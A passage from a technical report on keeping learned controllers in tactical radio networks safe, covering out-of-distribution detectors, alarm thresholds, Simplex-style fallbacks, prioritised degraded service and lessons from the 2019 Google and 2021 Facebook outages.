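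Here x can be a state, an action or a sequence. A state is unfamiliar if it was rare in training. If packet loss never passed 10 per cent in training, a reading of 80 per cent near a jammer is clearly out of distribution.

An unfamiliar action is one that the agent has seldom or never tried in its current state. *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) explains why such actions matter for agents that learn from stored records and cannot experiment. The agent estimates the reward for each action, but the records cannot correct its estimate for an action that nobody took. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5 points, and each estimate is wrong by up to 3 points in either direction. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is probably above 7, so it tends to choose whichever action it overrates most. A common remedy is to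 subtract a penalty from the estimates for untried actions during training.

Unfamiliar sequences are harder to spot because each reading in them can be ordinary. Suppose that in training, raising the power reduced packet loss 95 per cent of the time. In the field, a jammer that reacts to power makes the loss worse on five attempts in a row. If the attempts were independent, the probability of this under training conditions would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Yet the agent could have seen each reading of power and loss many times in training.

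*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between reaching a rarely visited state and working in an environment that responds differently to the agent's actions. The reactive jammer is an example of a changed environment, and so is an intruder with new capabilities. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) warns that such an intruder may weaken defenders trained against a fixed set of attacks.

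Broken equipment can also produce strange readings. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) separates anomalies in what the agent observes from anomalies in how its environment behaves. A detector that monitors only packet loss could not distinguish a damaged receiver from a new jammer.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

| | The controller acts well | The controller acts badly |
|---|---|---|
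| **Familiar conditions** | Normal operation, no alarm | Missed failure, such as a power increase that a faulty reward favours |
| **Unfamiliar conditions** | False alarm, such as a new valley where the usual routing still works | Useful alarm, such as a new jammer that defeats the usual response |

The same controller can cope with some unfamiliar conditions and fail in others. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) tested learned controllers that decide how much computing capacity a service needs. One, trained on a randomly varying workload, never missed its service target on constant, periodic or ramped workloads, but had 13.7 violations on bursty workloads and 19.1 on sudden surges. In cyber defence, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that KEEP could defend networks it had never seen against attackers with new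 behaviour. But KEEP is also one of the two defenders whose losses rose sixfold against the more destructive attacker.

A controller can fail while each of its readings looks normal on its own, as happened with Park, the learned load balancer. Hè and colleagues learned rules for recognising Park's failures, one of which has four conditions: a small job, extra work on a slow server, little work on a fast one, and uneven load overall. Each condition alone holds in about a quarter or more of normal readings. In one such failure, Park sent 97 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers, and a detector that checked the readings one at a time would probably have raised no alarm.

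In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) found that the link between novelty and error can be weak. They simulated a 5G receiver with a learned model that estimates how the radio channel distorts a signal. As with a controller, the operator needs to know when to stop trusting the model, although it does not choose actions. The receiver measures the model's errors by withholding a quarter of the known reference signals from it, using it to reconstruct the channel at those positions, and comparing the result with the signals received there.

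Darabi and colleagues compared this check with two novelty detectors, one for the model's inputs and one for its internal activations. They set all three to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time on one familiar type of channel, then tested them on other types. The last column below is an added calculation that assumes a tenth of all time windows are harmful.

| What the monitor checks | Harmful windows flagged | Harmless windows flagged | Alarms that are useful |
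|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 82% | 9% | 50% |
| Internal activations | 58% | 34% | 16% |
| Inputs | 38% | 31% | 12% |

Alarms at random times would be useful 10 per cent of the time, so the input detector was hardly better than chance. The activation detector flagged 59 per cent of windows on one channel type that the model was not trained on, although the model's errors there were almost the same as on the channel it was trained on.

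Averaging over five windows improved the error check, which then flagged 96 per cent of harmful windows and 8 per cent of harmless ones. It made the novelty detectors worse, raising the false alarm rate to 60 per cent for the detector that uses activations and 53 per cent for the one that uses inputs. Averaging removes random noise but not a harmless change in conditions, so it makes that change easier to detect.

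### Three warning signals for a video controller

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) gives an early comparison of signals for deciding when a network controller should hand over to a simpler method. The controller was Pensieve, a learned controller for streamed video, and the simpler method was a heuristic that chooses the video quality from the amount of video already in the buffer.

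To compute the novelty signal, software calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements at each step. It joins several of the latest pairs into one sample and passes it to a one-class support vector machine, a program that has learned a boundary around most of the training data. The program outputs +1 for a sample inside the boundary and −1 for one outside.

The policy signal comes from five copies of Pensieve, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each copy gives a probability for every possible action. Their disagreement is:

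policy disagreement = sum over copies i of KL(pᵢ, p̄)

KL(p, q) = sum over actions a of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here pᵢ is one copy's set of probabilities and p̄ is the average. The value signal uses five networks that estimate the total future reward from the current state:

value disagreement = sum over networks i of |Vᵢ − V̄|

For both signals, Rotman and colleagues discard the two outputs furthest from the average and use the remaining three. If the remaining three copies of the policy give the same probabilities, their disagreement is 0. If two give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair of actions and the third gives 0.1 and 0.9, their disagreement is about 1.0. Value estimates of 48, 50 and 52 have a disagreement of 4, while estimates of 20, 50 and 80 have one of 60.

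The novelty detector triggers the fallback only after it reports an unfamiliar sample three times in a row. The other two signals trigger it only when the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. This test can miss disagreement that is high but steady, because steady disagreement has no variance. A sudden jump in disagreement raises the variance for four steps, but a slow increase might never trigger the fallback.

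The experiment used six datasets: measurements from a Norwegian 3G network and a Belgian 4G network, and four sets of artificial throughput values. Training on each dataset and testing on every other gives 30 mismatched pairs. Pensieve always beat the heuristic when the training and test data came from the same dataset. On the mismatched pairs it usually did worse than the heuristic, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random.

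All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results on unfamiliar data. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst-case result, which makes it the safer choice. Value disagreement had the best single result, perhaps because it let Pensieve keep running in unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle. Policy disagreement did worst overall, with an average below that of random choices, although its median was marginally the best. Rotman and colleagues suspect that several different policies can be equally good, so the copies disagree even on familiar data. The threshold then has to be loose, so real problems go undetected.

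On familiar data, each protected version performed worse than Pensieve alone but better than the heuristic, because false alarms sometimes switched control from Pensieve to the weaker heuristic. Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three signals reduced performance on familiar data by the same amount, which makes the comparison on unfamiliar data fairer.

Only two of the 30 pairs combine two sets of real measurements. The other 28 include artificial data, in which each throughput value is independent of the one before, unlike on a real radio link. Two of the artificial datasets also have the same exponential shape and differ only by a factor of two in scale, which further reduces the variety among the pairs. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of signal matters, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in a tactical network.

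Novelty detection was also much faster. It took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each copy of the policy and four hours for each value network. On a desktop computer, each check took 0.5 milliseconds with novelty detection, 3 milliseconds with the policies and 4 milliseconds with the value networks. These delays hardly matter for video, but 4 milliseconds would be 40 per cent of the time that Sage, the congestion controller, has for each decision.

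### What later experiments support and contradict

Several later studies rate detectors by the probability that an unfamiliar case receives a higher anomaly score than a familiar one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Simple novelty detection has done fairly well by this measure. Aljaafari and colleagues tested one such detector, DEEDEE, on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. For each measurement, DEEDEE uses two numbers: the average of the last ten readings, and how closely the latest reading resembles the others. In 17 of 24 tests with noise that persisted from one step to the next, it did at least as well as a detector that uses 794 features. An ensemble of learned models that predicted the next state scored 0.66 or less in 21 of the 24.

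The ranking reversed for other kinds of change. When Aljaafari and colleagues severely altered the forces on the robot arm or its response to commands, the ensemble scored 0.95 to 0.99 in four of five tests, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72 in the same four. No detector was reliable for every kind of change, which is a weakness when the enemy chooses the kind of change.

DEEDEE's scores also had little relation to how much a disturbance harmed the controller's performance. In one pole-balancing test, it scored 0.90 for noise that reduced the controller's reward by 1 per cent and 0.93 for noise that halved it, so a supervisor would receive nearly the same warning in both cases.

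Prashant and colleagues found a weakness in detectors that rely on an agent's own uncertainty. On four simulated tasks, one such detector scored 0.76 to 0.88 at recognising rarely visited states, but only 0.38 to 0.67 at detecting changes in physical parameters such as gravity. The agent had learned its uncertainty estimates before the change, so it could be confident even when it was wrong. Their own detector predicts the next state from the current one and raises an alarm when the prediction fails. It scored 0.70 to 0.86 on the same parameter changes. It would be the more natural choice against a jammer that reacts to the agent.

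The members of an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, use the spread of several neural networks' predictions to bound the error of a robot's learned model. They call this measure heuristic, and their proof of safety holds only while the true error stays within the bound. If three models predict distances of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 metres and the true distance is 7, the error of about 2 metres falls well outside a bound of two or three standard deviations.

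One improvement is to look for novelty in the features that the policy itself uses. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this for robots, on the grounds that unusual internal features indicate failure better than unusual raw observations do. Simulations by Darabi and colleagues also support this approach. Their activation detector did better than their input detector, though it still flagged a third of harmless windows.

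*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) tested a new detector on simulated learned jammers whose strategies were not included in its training. The detector recognised them with a probability of 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for an existing detector. Recognising a new jammer is useful but does not show whether the controller is responding badly to it.

### Checking performance instead of novelty

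A network that can measure its own performance may not need to measure how far current conditions differ from those in training. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) describes a controller that assumes conditions have changed when the measured quantity it is meant to minimize, such as delay, rises above a set multiple of its recent best value. For example, if the multiple were 1.5 and the recent best delay were 20 milliseconds, any delay above 30 milliseconds would count as a change.

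A fall in performance means little until engineers compare it with what another method would have achieved, as they do when calculating regret. Darabi and colleagues run a conventional estimator beside the learned one and test both on the same withheld signals. This identified the more accurate estimator in 124 of 130 simulated conditions. The comparison is harder for a controller because two policies cannot both set a node's power at the same moment, and each choice changes what happens next. A digital twin could estimate what the other policy would have achieved, but only as accurately as it models the jammer.

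The measured error must also be the kind that affects the system's performance. When Darabi and colleagues chose between estimators by average error, the receiver failed to decode 33 to 39 per cent of data blocks in a test with changing channels. Always using the conventional estimator would have lost only 16 to 17 per cent, because the learned model's errors were smaller on average but did more damage to decoding. Choosing by a measure that accounted for this reduced the failures to 19 to 20 per cent.

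Agents in a tactical network can count lost packets but cannot measure whether an enemy has located a transmitter. An unfamiliar pattern of interference is a better warning of that danger than packet loss. A fixed limit on transmit power can also reduce the risk, and it needs no detector.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold from data with a known limit on the error rate. Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025), in *Conformal Calibration*, review their use in wireless networks. Applied to a novelty detector, the basic method has four steps:

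1. Engineers collect n anomaly scores from normal conditions, using data that played no part in training.
2. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. The detector raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the threshold.

The probability of a false alarm on a new normal reading is then at most α, however poor the detector is. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 scores, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score. This limit holds on average over the sets of scores the engineers might have collected, so with 999 scores there is a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 0.3 per cent.

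The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new scores would be equally probable in any order. Independent readings taken under unchanged conditions meet this requirement, but consecutive readings from a moving radio don't, because each resembles the last. Twenty nodes checked once a second would produce 999 scores in 50 seconds, but all of those scores would describe a single situation. An alarm rate measured on a dry plain also may not hold in a wet forest.

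Even when the assumption holds, the method limits false alarms but not missed failures. Prashant and colleagues claim to guarantee a chosen detection rate, but they calibrate their threshold only on the training environment, which contains no information about how an unfamiliar environment will score. With a single prediction model, a threshold set for 95 per cent detection would achieve it if unfamiliar transitions always had prediction errors at least as large as familiar ones, but it would also flag 95 per cent of familiar transitions. They reduce these false alarms by requiring five models to agree, which weakens the argument for the detection rate. Their test scores are better evidence for the detector than the guarantee is.

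An online version adjusts the threshold after each decision:

new threshold = old threshold − step size × (measured loss − target loss)

In this version, the threshold applies to the model's confidence in each possible outcome. Lowering it makes the system plan for more outcomes and act more cautiously. Simeone and colleagues explain that the method keeps the average loss near the target in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the data. But it needs regular feedback about the loss. Jamming may block that feedback, and none exists for exposure. A long-run average also allows long failures. A ten-hour mission could meet a 5 per cent target despite half an hour of continuous failure.

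An average error rate can hide failures in rare but critical decisions. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each type of decision on the chance that the controller acts wrongly. Critical decisions in a tactical network would also need their own threshold, although collecting enough examples of them could take many exercises.

### False alarms at 72,000 checks an hour

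A detector that checks each of Ray's 20 agents once a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it raises 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and few supervisors would take its alarms seriously for long.

Suppose the fallback starts only after three alarms in a row on the same node. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The fallback would then start falsely 0.000072 times an hour, or about once every 19 months of continuous running.

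Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a node that drives behind a hill may produce odd readings for several seconds. If half of all false alarms are followed immediately by another, the 72 alarms form about 36 runs, and a quarter of those runs reach three alarms. The network then has nine false triggers an hour, around 125,000 times as many as the independent calculation predicts. The hourly rate of individual alarms is the same in both cases, so engineers also have to measure how long the runs last.

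Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays the response to a real problem. If each check has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the problem, independently of the others, three detections in a row take 4.8 seconds on average. If the chance is 50 per cent, they take 14 seconds. In the earlier example, an enemy needed 15 seconds to locate a node, so a 14-second delay would leave the supervisor almost no time to act.

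A cumulative sum, often known as CUSUM, uses the size of each score as well as the number of alarms. At each check, the detector updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + score − normal average − allowance)

A cumulative sum test keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their normal average plus an allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If the normal average is 10, the allowance is 2 and the limit is 8, scores of 15 add 3 each time and trigger an alarm at the third check. Scores of 13 add only 1 each time, so they trigger an alarm at the ninth check. A rule that required three scores above 14 would never detect a steady run of 13s.

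CUSUM also needs good calibration data. Darabi and colleagues set it to allow an average of one false alarm in 50, 100 or 200 windows. With 100 windows of calibration data, it met the target in 113 of 135 tests, and in the worst case false alarms were five times as frequent as intended. Most failures occurred when the radio signal was strong. In those conditions, the model's own errors dominated the scores, and very large errors were more common than the formula assumed. A threshold that allowed for these extremes met the target in 128 tests, and in all 135 with 200 windows of data. However, it took about a fifth longer to detect changes in the one run where they measured the delay.

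Most of these simulations used a new, independent device in each window. Darabi and colleagues did not test false alarms on a device that stayed in view for many windows. That situation is normal for a military radio and is the most likely to produce long runs.

### Who sets the threshold, and on what data

The right threshold depends on the harm from each kind of mistake, which engineers cannot decide alone. Let p be the probability that the controller is failing, H the harm if it continues while failing, and F the harm from an unnecessary switch to the fallback. Switching is better when:

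p > F / (F + H)

If F is 5 and H is 95, the network should switch once p passes 5 per cent. For a hidden patrol, H might be 495, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. A commander should judge F and H, and engineers have to show how the detector's score relates to p.

More caution usually lowers overall performance. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) added checks to learned video controllers and tested them under simulated or recorded Starlink conditions, where controllers without the checks had many severe failures. For one controller, a stricter version of the checks cut severe sessions from 12.3 to 11.0 per cent but lowered the overall quality score by about 1 per cent. A medical evacuation team would probably accept that trade-off, though a video company might reasonably refuse it.

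Normal data can show how many false alarms a threshold will produce, but estimating missed failures requires examples of failure. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses such examples for a controller in an electricity network. It identifies states in data not used for training where the controller did much worse than a reference policy. It then sets the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of those states fail to trigger the fallback. With 200 such states and a 5 per cent limit, at least 190 must trigger it.

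Normal data and failure data can require incompatible thresholds. For example, keeping false alarms down to 0.1 per cent on normal data might require a threshold of at least 40, while catching 95 per cent of the failures requires one of at most 30. The engineers then need either a better detector or a commander who will accept more false alarms or more missed failures. The worst cases from a search like REGUARD's are a good source of failures if the engineers reserve some for setting the threshold.

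Sometimes the limit is how many alarms people can investigate. If a supervisor can investigate six an hour, the engineers can choose the threshold that produces six and then estimate how many failures it misses. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to tasks such as detecting interference. An operational constraint fixes the size of the prediction, and the method then estimates the resulting error rate, with a guarantee.

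The team that trained the controller should not be the only one to choose the test data, because a low alarm rate makes its product look better. A separate test team could hold recordings from several exercises, in different terrain and weather, and count each exercise as roughly one independent sample, even if it contains thousands of readings. Updating the detector's baseline of normal readings in the field is risky. Darabi and colleagues had extra false alarms when they reset their baseline using only three windows of data, and an enemy who increased jamming slowly could cause the detector to treat it as normal.

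The value of F also depends on how good the fallback is. Conventional routing did so badly in Ray's emergency that switching to it unnecessarily then would have done serious harm. A network with a better fallback can use a more sensitive detector, because unnecessary switches do less harm.

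## Falling back without losing the network

When an alarm takes control away from the learned policy, a simpler fallback policy has to run the network, and a poor fallback can do more damage than the learned policy would have done. To fail gracefully, the network must keep essential services running, such as message delivery, and still respond to its supervisor's commands so that the supervisor can recover control.

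Engineers can choose between four kinds of behaviour after a failure:

| Behaviour | What happens | When it works well | Danger in a tactical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping safely | The system ceases to act | Lifts, presses and other machines that can stand still | Orders and warnings stop too |
| Holding the last settings | Routes, channels and power stay as they were | A controller that will be back within seconds | The settings go out of date as nodes move |
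| Continuing at a reduced level | A simpler method carries the most important traffic | A lasting loss of capacity | Someone has to decide what to drop |
| Rolling back | The nodes restore an earlier configuration | A recent change that caused the trouble | The earlier configuration may no longer fit |

A node can also combine them, for example by holding its settings for five seconds and then continuing at a reduced level.

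### Which messages should survive

A network cannot safely shut down and wait for an engineer, as a faulty lift can, because people depend on it from minute to minute and the command to restart it may have to travel over the links that have stopped.

Reduced service requires ranking the demands on the network. Suppose the network in Ray's emergency normally carries 8 megabits per second. The emergency broadcast doubles the demand to 16, while jamming limits the fallback to 3.2. The demands below are invented.

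| Rank | Traffic | Demand (megabits per second) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop commands, confirmations and routing messages | 0.1 | Nobody can recover control without them |
| 2 | Warnings, orders and evacuation requests | 0.2 | They are short, and lives may depend on them |
| 3 | Position reports | 0.5 | Missing reports can contribute to friendly fire |
| 4 | The emergency broadcast | 8.0 | Its essential content would fit into a short text at rank 2 |
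| 5 | Video, images and routine data | 7.2 | Most of it can wait |

If the nodes dropped packets at random, four-fifths of the traffic would be lost, including four out of five warnings. With the ranking, the first three classes use 0.8 megabits per second and arrive in full, which leaves 2.4 for the broadcast. Each class also needs a cap, or a captured node could label its video as a warning and crowd out the other nodes' traffic. A commander should be able to change the ranking, since video from a drone guiding an evacuation may matter more than routine position reports.

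Google's network did something similar during an outage in June 2019. *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (Sloss, 2019) explains that when affected regions lost the use of more than half their capacity, the network dropped bulky, less urgent traffic to preserve small, urgent flows. Google Cloud Storage carried 30 per cent less traffic, while Google Search users had only a short delay. But the congestion also slowed the engineers who were trying to restore the configuration, so traffic needed for repairs should have the highest priority.

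### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for switching between a complicated controller and a trusted one is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Lui Sha, describes the design in Sha's 2001 paper as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. It combines an advanced controller (here, the learned policy), a baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that monitors the system and switches between the two controllers.

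Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the logic, which works as follows:

1. Engineers define the admissible states, in which the system meets all its safety requirements.
2. They work out which of these are recoverable, meaning that the baseline could take over and keep the system safe from then on.
3. At each check, the decision module calculates the worst change that could occur before the next one. If that change could take the system out of the recoverable states, the baseline takes over immediately.
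4. The advanced controller gets control back once the margin is large enough.

The second step determines how early the switch has to happen. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft safety controller that rolls and pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. The manoeuvre cannot prevent a collision if it starts too low.

In a network, the baseline may need time to find routes. Suppose a warning must arrive within 20 seconds, conventional routing takes 8 seconds to rebuild its routes and deliver the message, and the monitor checks once a second. The monitor must be set to switch when the oldest warning has waited at most 11 seconds, because the check may come up to a second late and 11 + 1 + 8 = 20. If jamming increases the 8 seconds to 15, the limit falls to 4. If rebuilding and delivery take more than 19 seconds, no limit is short enough. Running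 conventional routing in the background would keep its routes fresh, but would require extra transmissions that an enemy could trace.

An out-of-distribution detector cannot replace this monitor, because it can flag unfamiliar conditions when the baseline still has plenty of time to recover and miss familiar ones that leave it almost none.

The guarantee depends on how well the engineers know which states are recoverable, a limit that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also stresses. Nobody can prove that conventional routing will keep a jammed network above a given throughput, and conventional routing did badly in Ray's simulation. A baseline for a tactical network should therefore guarantee something modest, such as delivering short warnings within 20 seconds if any usable path exists.

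Engineers may not need to verify the baseline controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that replaces advance verification with checks while the system runs. In simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, the method prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands.

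All these designs need the safeguards to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system fault that crashes the monitor or the baseline controller removes the protection. On a radio, the fallback and its monitor would ideally run on a separate processor.

### Always having a way back

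A related method checks each learned action for a way back before allowing it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, do this in four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. Software searches for a backup trajectory, a sequence of later actions that would bring the system to a known safe set of states despite any disturbance within stated limits.
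3. If a trajectory exists, the action goes ahead and the software stores the trajectory. If the action needs a change to make this possible, the software makes the smallest one that works.
4. If the search fails, the system follows the last stored trajectory, and a safe controller takes over at the end of it.

In outline, the proof is that the system takes a learned action only when it already has a plan that leads to safety. If the search for a new plan fails, it still has the previous one.

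Suppose an agent is about to move five nodes to a new channel. The stored plan could be for any node that receives nothing from the others for 5 seconds to return to an agreed reserve channel. Every node must have the plan before the move, because it has to work when the nodes cannot communicate. It also has to work if one node fails, so the engineers should count the loss of any single node as a possible disturbance.

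Wabersich and Zeilinger prove their result for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and illustrate it with numerical examples. The proof does not cover a jammer that follows the nodes to the reserve channel, because that is more than a small disturbance added to a linear system. If the engineers allow for a jammer that can be on every channel at once, no backup plan will pass the test.

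### Why averaging is not a safeguard

Instead of switching, a designer might blend the two controllers:

action = ρ × learned action + (1 − ρ) × baseline action

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, prove that no fixed ρ above zero, however small, can guarantee a bounded loss. Their safety requirement limits total risk to 1 + λ times what the baseline would have incurred. If the learned controller can be arbitrarily bad, a fixed blend can break this limit however large λ is.

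Suppose, as an invented example, that risk is the square of the distance from a safe water level. The baseline's action would leave the tank 1 unit away, and the learned action would leave it 101 units away. A blend that gives the learned action a weight of ρ = 0.1 leaves the tank 0.9 + 10.1 = 11 units away, so its risk is 121 times the baseline's. Real pumps and radios have physical limits that bound the error, but the ratio can still be very large when the baseline's risk is close to zero. Averaging makes no sense for some network settings. For example, the average of channels 1 and 11 is channel 6, which may be jammed.

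Adjusting ρ at every step to stay just within the limit can also fail. The learned actions may have left the system in a worse state than the baseline would have reached, so that every available action breaks the limit. Yang and colleagues solve this by holding some of the allowance in reserve:

total risk so far + reserve ≤ (1 + λ) × baseline's total risk

The reserve grows with the squared distance between the actual state and the state the baseline would have reached. If the baseline's total is 100 and λ is 0.5, the limit is 150. The software rejects an action that brings the total to 140 if it also requires a reserve of 20, because the sum of 160 exceeds the limit. This check ensures that the baseline's own action is always available.

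Their case study involves controlling rooftop water tanks, where software can calculate what the baseline would have done because people's water use does not depend on the pump. That calculation would be much less reliable in a tactical network, because a jammer that reacts to transmissions would have behaved differently under conventional routing.

### When only some nodes fall back

Twenty nodes seldom run into trouble at the same time, so some may be using the fallback while others still use the learned policy. In the distributed version of Simplex by Mehmood and colleagues, each agent switches independently. The method splits the safety condition for each pair of neighbours into two equal halves, and each agent meets its own half without negotiating. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 robots moving as a flock. Without the safeguard, robots came too close to each other several times before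 the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With the safeguard, robots never came too close, the flock settled at about 18 seconds, and the fallback was in control only 2.5 per cent of the time.

The proof assumes identical agents that sense their neighbours accurately. Robots can do this with their own sensors, but a radio node learns about distant routes through messages, which jamming delays. Carron, Sieber and Zeilinger (2020), in *Distributed Safe Learning using an Invariance-based Safety Framework*, also warn that interactions between subsystems can make the whole system unstable. Their local checks are simple enough for small computers only because their method calculates safe regions for the entire system beforehand.

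Routes can fail even if every node makes a sensible choice. Suppose the learned policy on node A sends messages for the gateway through B to avoid a jammed area, but node B has fallen back to the shortest path, which runs through A. Each message then bounces between them until it reaches its hop limit. If the limit is 16, a hundred messages cause 1,600 transmissions that an enemy can hear, and no message reaches the gateway.

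One remedy is to mark each message with the routing method in use when it was sent, and have every node forward it by that method. Nodes then need to keep both sets of routes. Settings that neighbours must share, such as the channel, should change for a whole group at an agreed time, or a node that falls back alone will lose contact with the others. A node can change its power limit without this coordination.

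Frequent switching also does damage. If rebuilding routes takes 5 seconds after each change of mode and the network changes mode every 10 seconds, it spends half its time rebuilding. In Mehmood and colleagues' simulation of a small electricity grid, switching back and forth caused sudden changes in voltage, although the voltage stayed within its limits. They reduce switching by making the condition for returning stricter than the condition for falling back. If the margin can shrink by at most 2 points in one step and the stricter condition requires enough margin for ten steps, the baseline takes over when the margin drops below 2 and hands back control only when it exceeds 20.

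### Returning control to the learned policy

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the learned policy when the system is "safe and stable". This test is too weak for a network, because low packet loss under the fallback may only mean that the fallback is working. The learned policy could fail again as soon as it resumes.

After an override, a learned controller may also resume with an outdated picture of its situation. Many policies have a memory that summarises earlier observations. During an override the memory keeps updating, but on events caused by someone else's actions. Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (October 2026), using a simulated drone that had to cross an area containing ten other aircraft. They ran each flight twice from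 the same starting conditions, once with a temporary override and once without, and left out flights that collided during the override or within 1.5 seconds of its end.

With a standard memory, the interrupted drone later collided in 15 per cent of pairs in which its uninterrupted twin did not. To separate the effect of memory from that of a changed position, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into its twin, which increased the collision rate by 4.6 per cent. Erasing the memory when control returned made matters worse, because the policy also lost useful information. Long overrides did the most harm. A single 2-second override caused 48 per cent of otherwise successful flights to fail, compared with about 30 per cent for four half-second overrides.

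Conrad and colleagues then gave the policy two extra inputs: the action it had proposed and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. The best of three designs reduced later collisions by 74 per cent without harming performance on uninterrupted flights. The ordinary policy was also trained with overrides, so that training alone does not explain the difference. In a small test with one human operator and 40 flights per design, overrides caused about 65 per cent of otherwise successful flights to fail with the ordinary policy, compared with 21 to 25 per cent with the new designs.

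The experiment used a simplified two-dimensional world, and its scripted overrides lasted at most 6 seconds, whereas a network fallback could last minutes. Still, the same mechanism would affect any network agent that stores in memory where the jamming was or which relays were busy. Engineers should train such an agent with fallbacks of realistic length and tell it when one is in progress. When the fallback ends, the agent could first regain control of routine choices, such as routes for low-priority traffic, and of transmit power only after those choices have gone well.

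### Two outages that disabled the repair tools

The best documented examples of losing control of a network come from two civilian companies. Neither company attributes its outage to a learned controller, but in both cases automation acted faster than people could respond.

On 2 June 2019, according to Google Cloud (2019), maintenance software at one location began to stop jobs that were due to pause. Two configuration errors and a bug caused it to stop the programs that control the network in several locations at once. Google had designed the network to "fail static", or keep its last settings, and this worked for several minutes. Then routes between the affected locations disappeared and the remaining links became congested.

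Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete for capacity on the congested network. They identified the cause after 76 minutes. By then the control programs had lost their configuration data, which the engineers had to rebuild and distribute. Full service returned almost four and a half hours after the outage began. In three regions, part of the virtual private network service had entered a fail-safe state to protect existing connections from bad changes, and it stayed there until someone intervened.

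Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began with a maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity. Facebook (2021) reports that the command disconnected all the company's data centres from each other, because a bug stopped an audit tool from blocking it. Under an automatic health rule, Facebook's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its services, withdraw their own routes if they cannot reach the data centres. The rule makes sense when one site has a fault, but all the sites lost contact together, so they all withdrew their routes and made the outage worse.

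The engineers had lost both their normal access and the separate emergency access. Many internal repair tools also depended on the name servers. People had to travel to the data centres, where strong physical security slowed them. They restored services gradually because a sudden surge of traffic and electricity use could have caused new failures. Facebook credits its regular failure drills for the smooth restart, although it had never practised losing the whole backbone. Communications of the ACM notes that the exact command, tool and bug remain uncertain, and Facebook's spokesman would not add to the company's account.

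### A second channel and changes that undo themselves

Both outages are evidence for having a separate management channel with its own path, power supply and login system. The channel is much less useful if the failures that disable the main network also disable it. If each is down 1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the main network's failures also disable the management channel, both are down 0.1 per cent of the time. Such shared failures do happen, as when Facebook's emergency access failed along with its main network.

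In a tactical network, the second channel could be a slow radio link on a different band. Nodes that only listened on it could receive a stop command without revealing their positions. The supervisor would then get no confirmation, and the sending station would still be exposed.

A second safeguard is a change that undoes itself unless someone confirms it:

1. The node saves its current settings in its own memory.
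2. It starts a timer, for example 20 seconds, and applies the change.
3. The supervisor's station sends a confirmation over the changed network.
4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the node restores the saved settings without waiting for instructions.

If a change cuts off the supervisor, the supervisor can't confirm it, so the change reverses automatically. Automatic reversal might have shortened Facebook's outage if the routers could have restored their old settings locally. Google's loss of configuration data shows why the saved copy must stay on the node. Google's remedies included storing the configuration and holding the last settings for longer.

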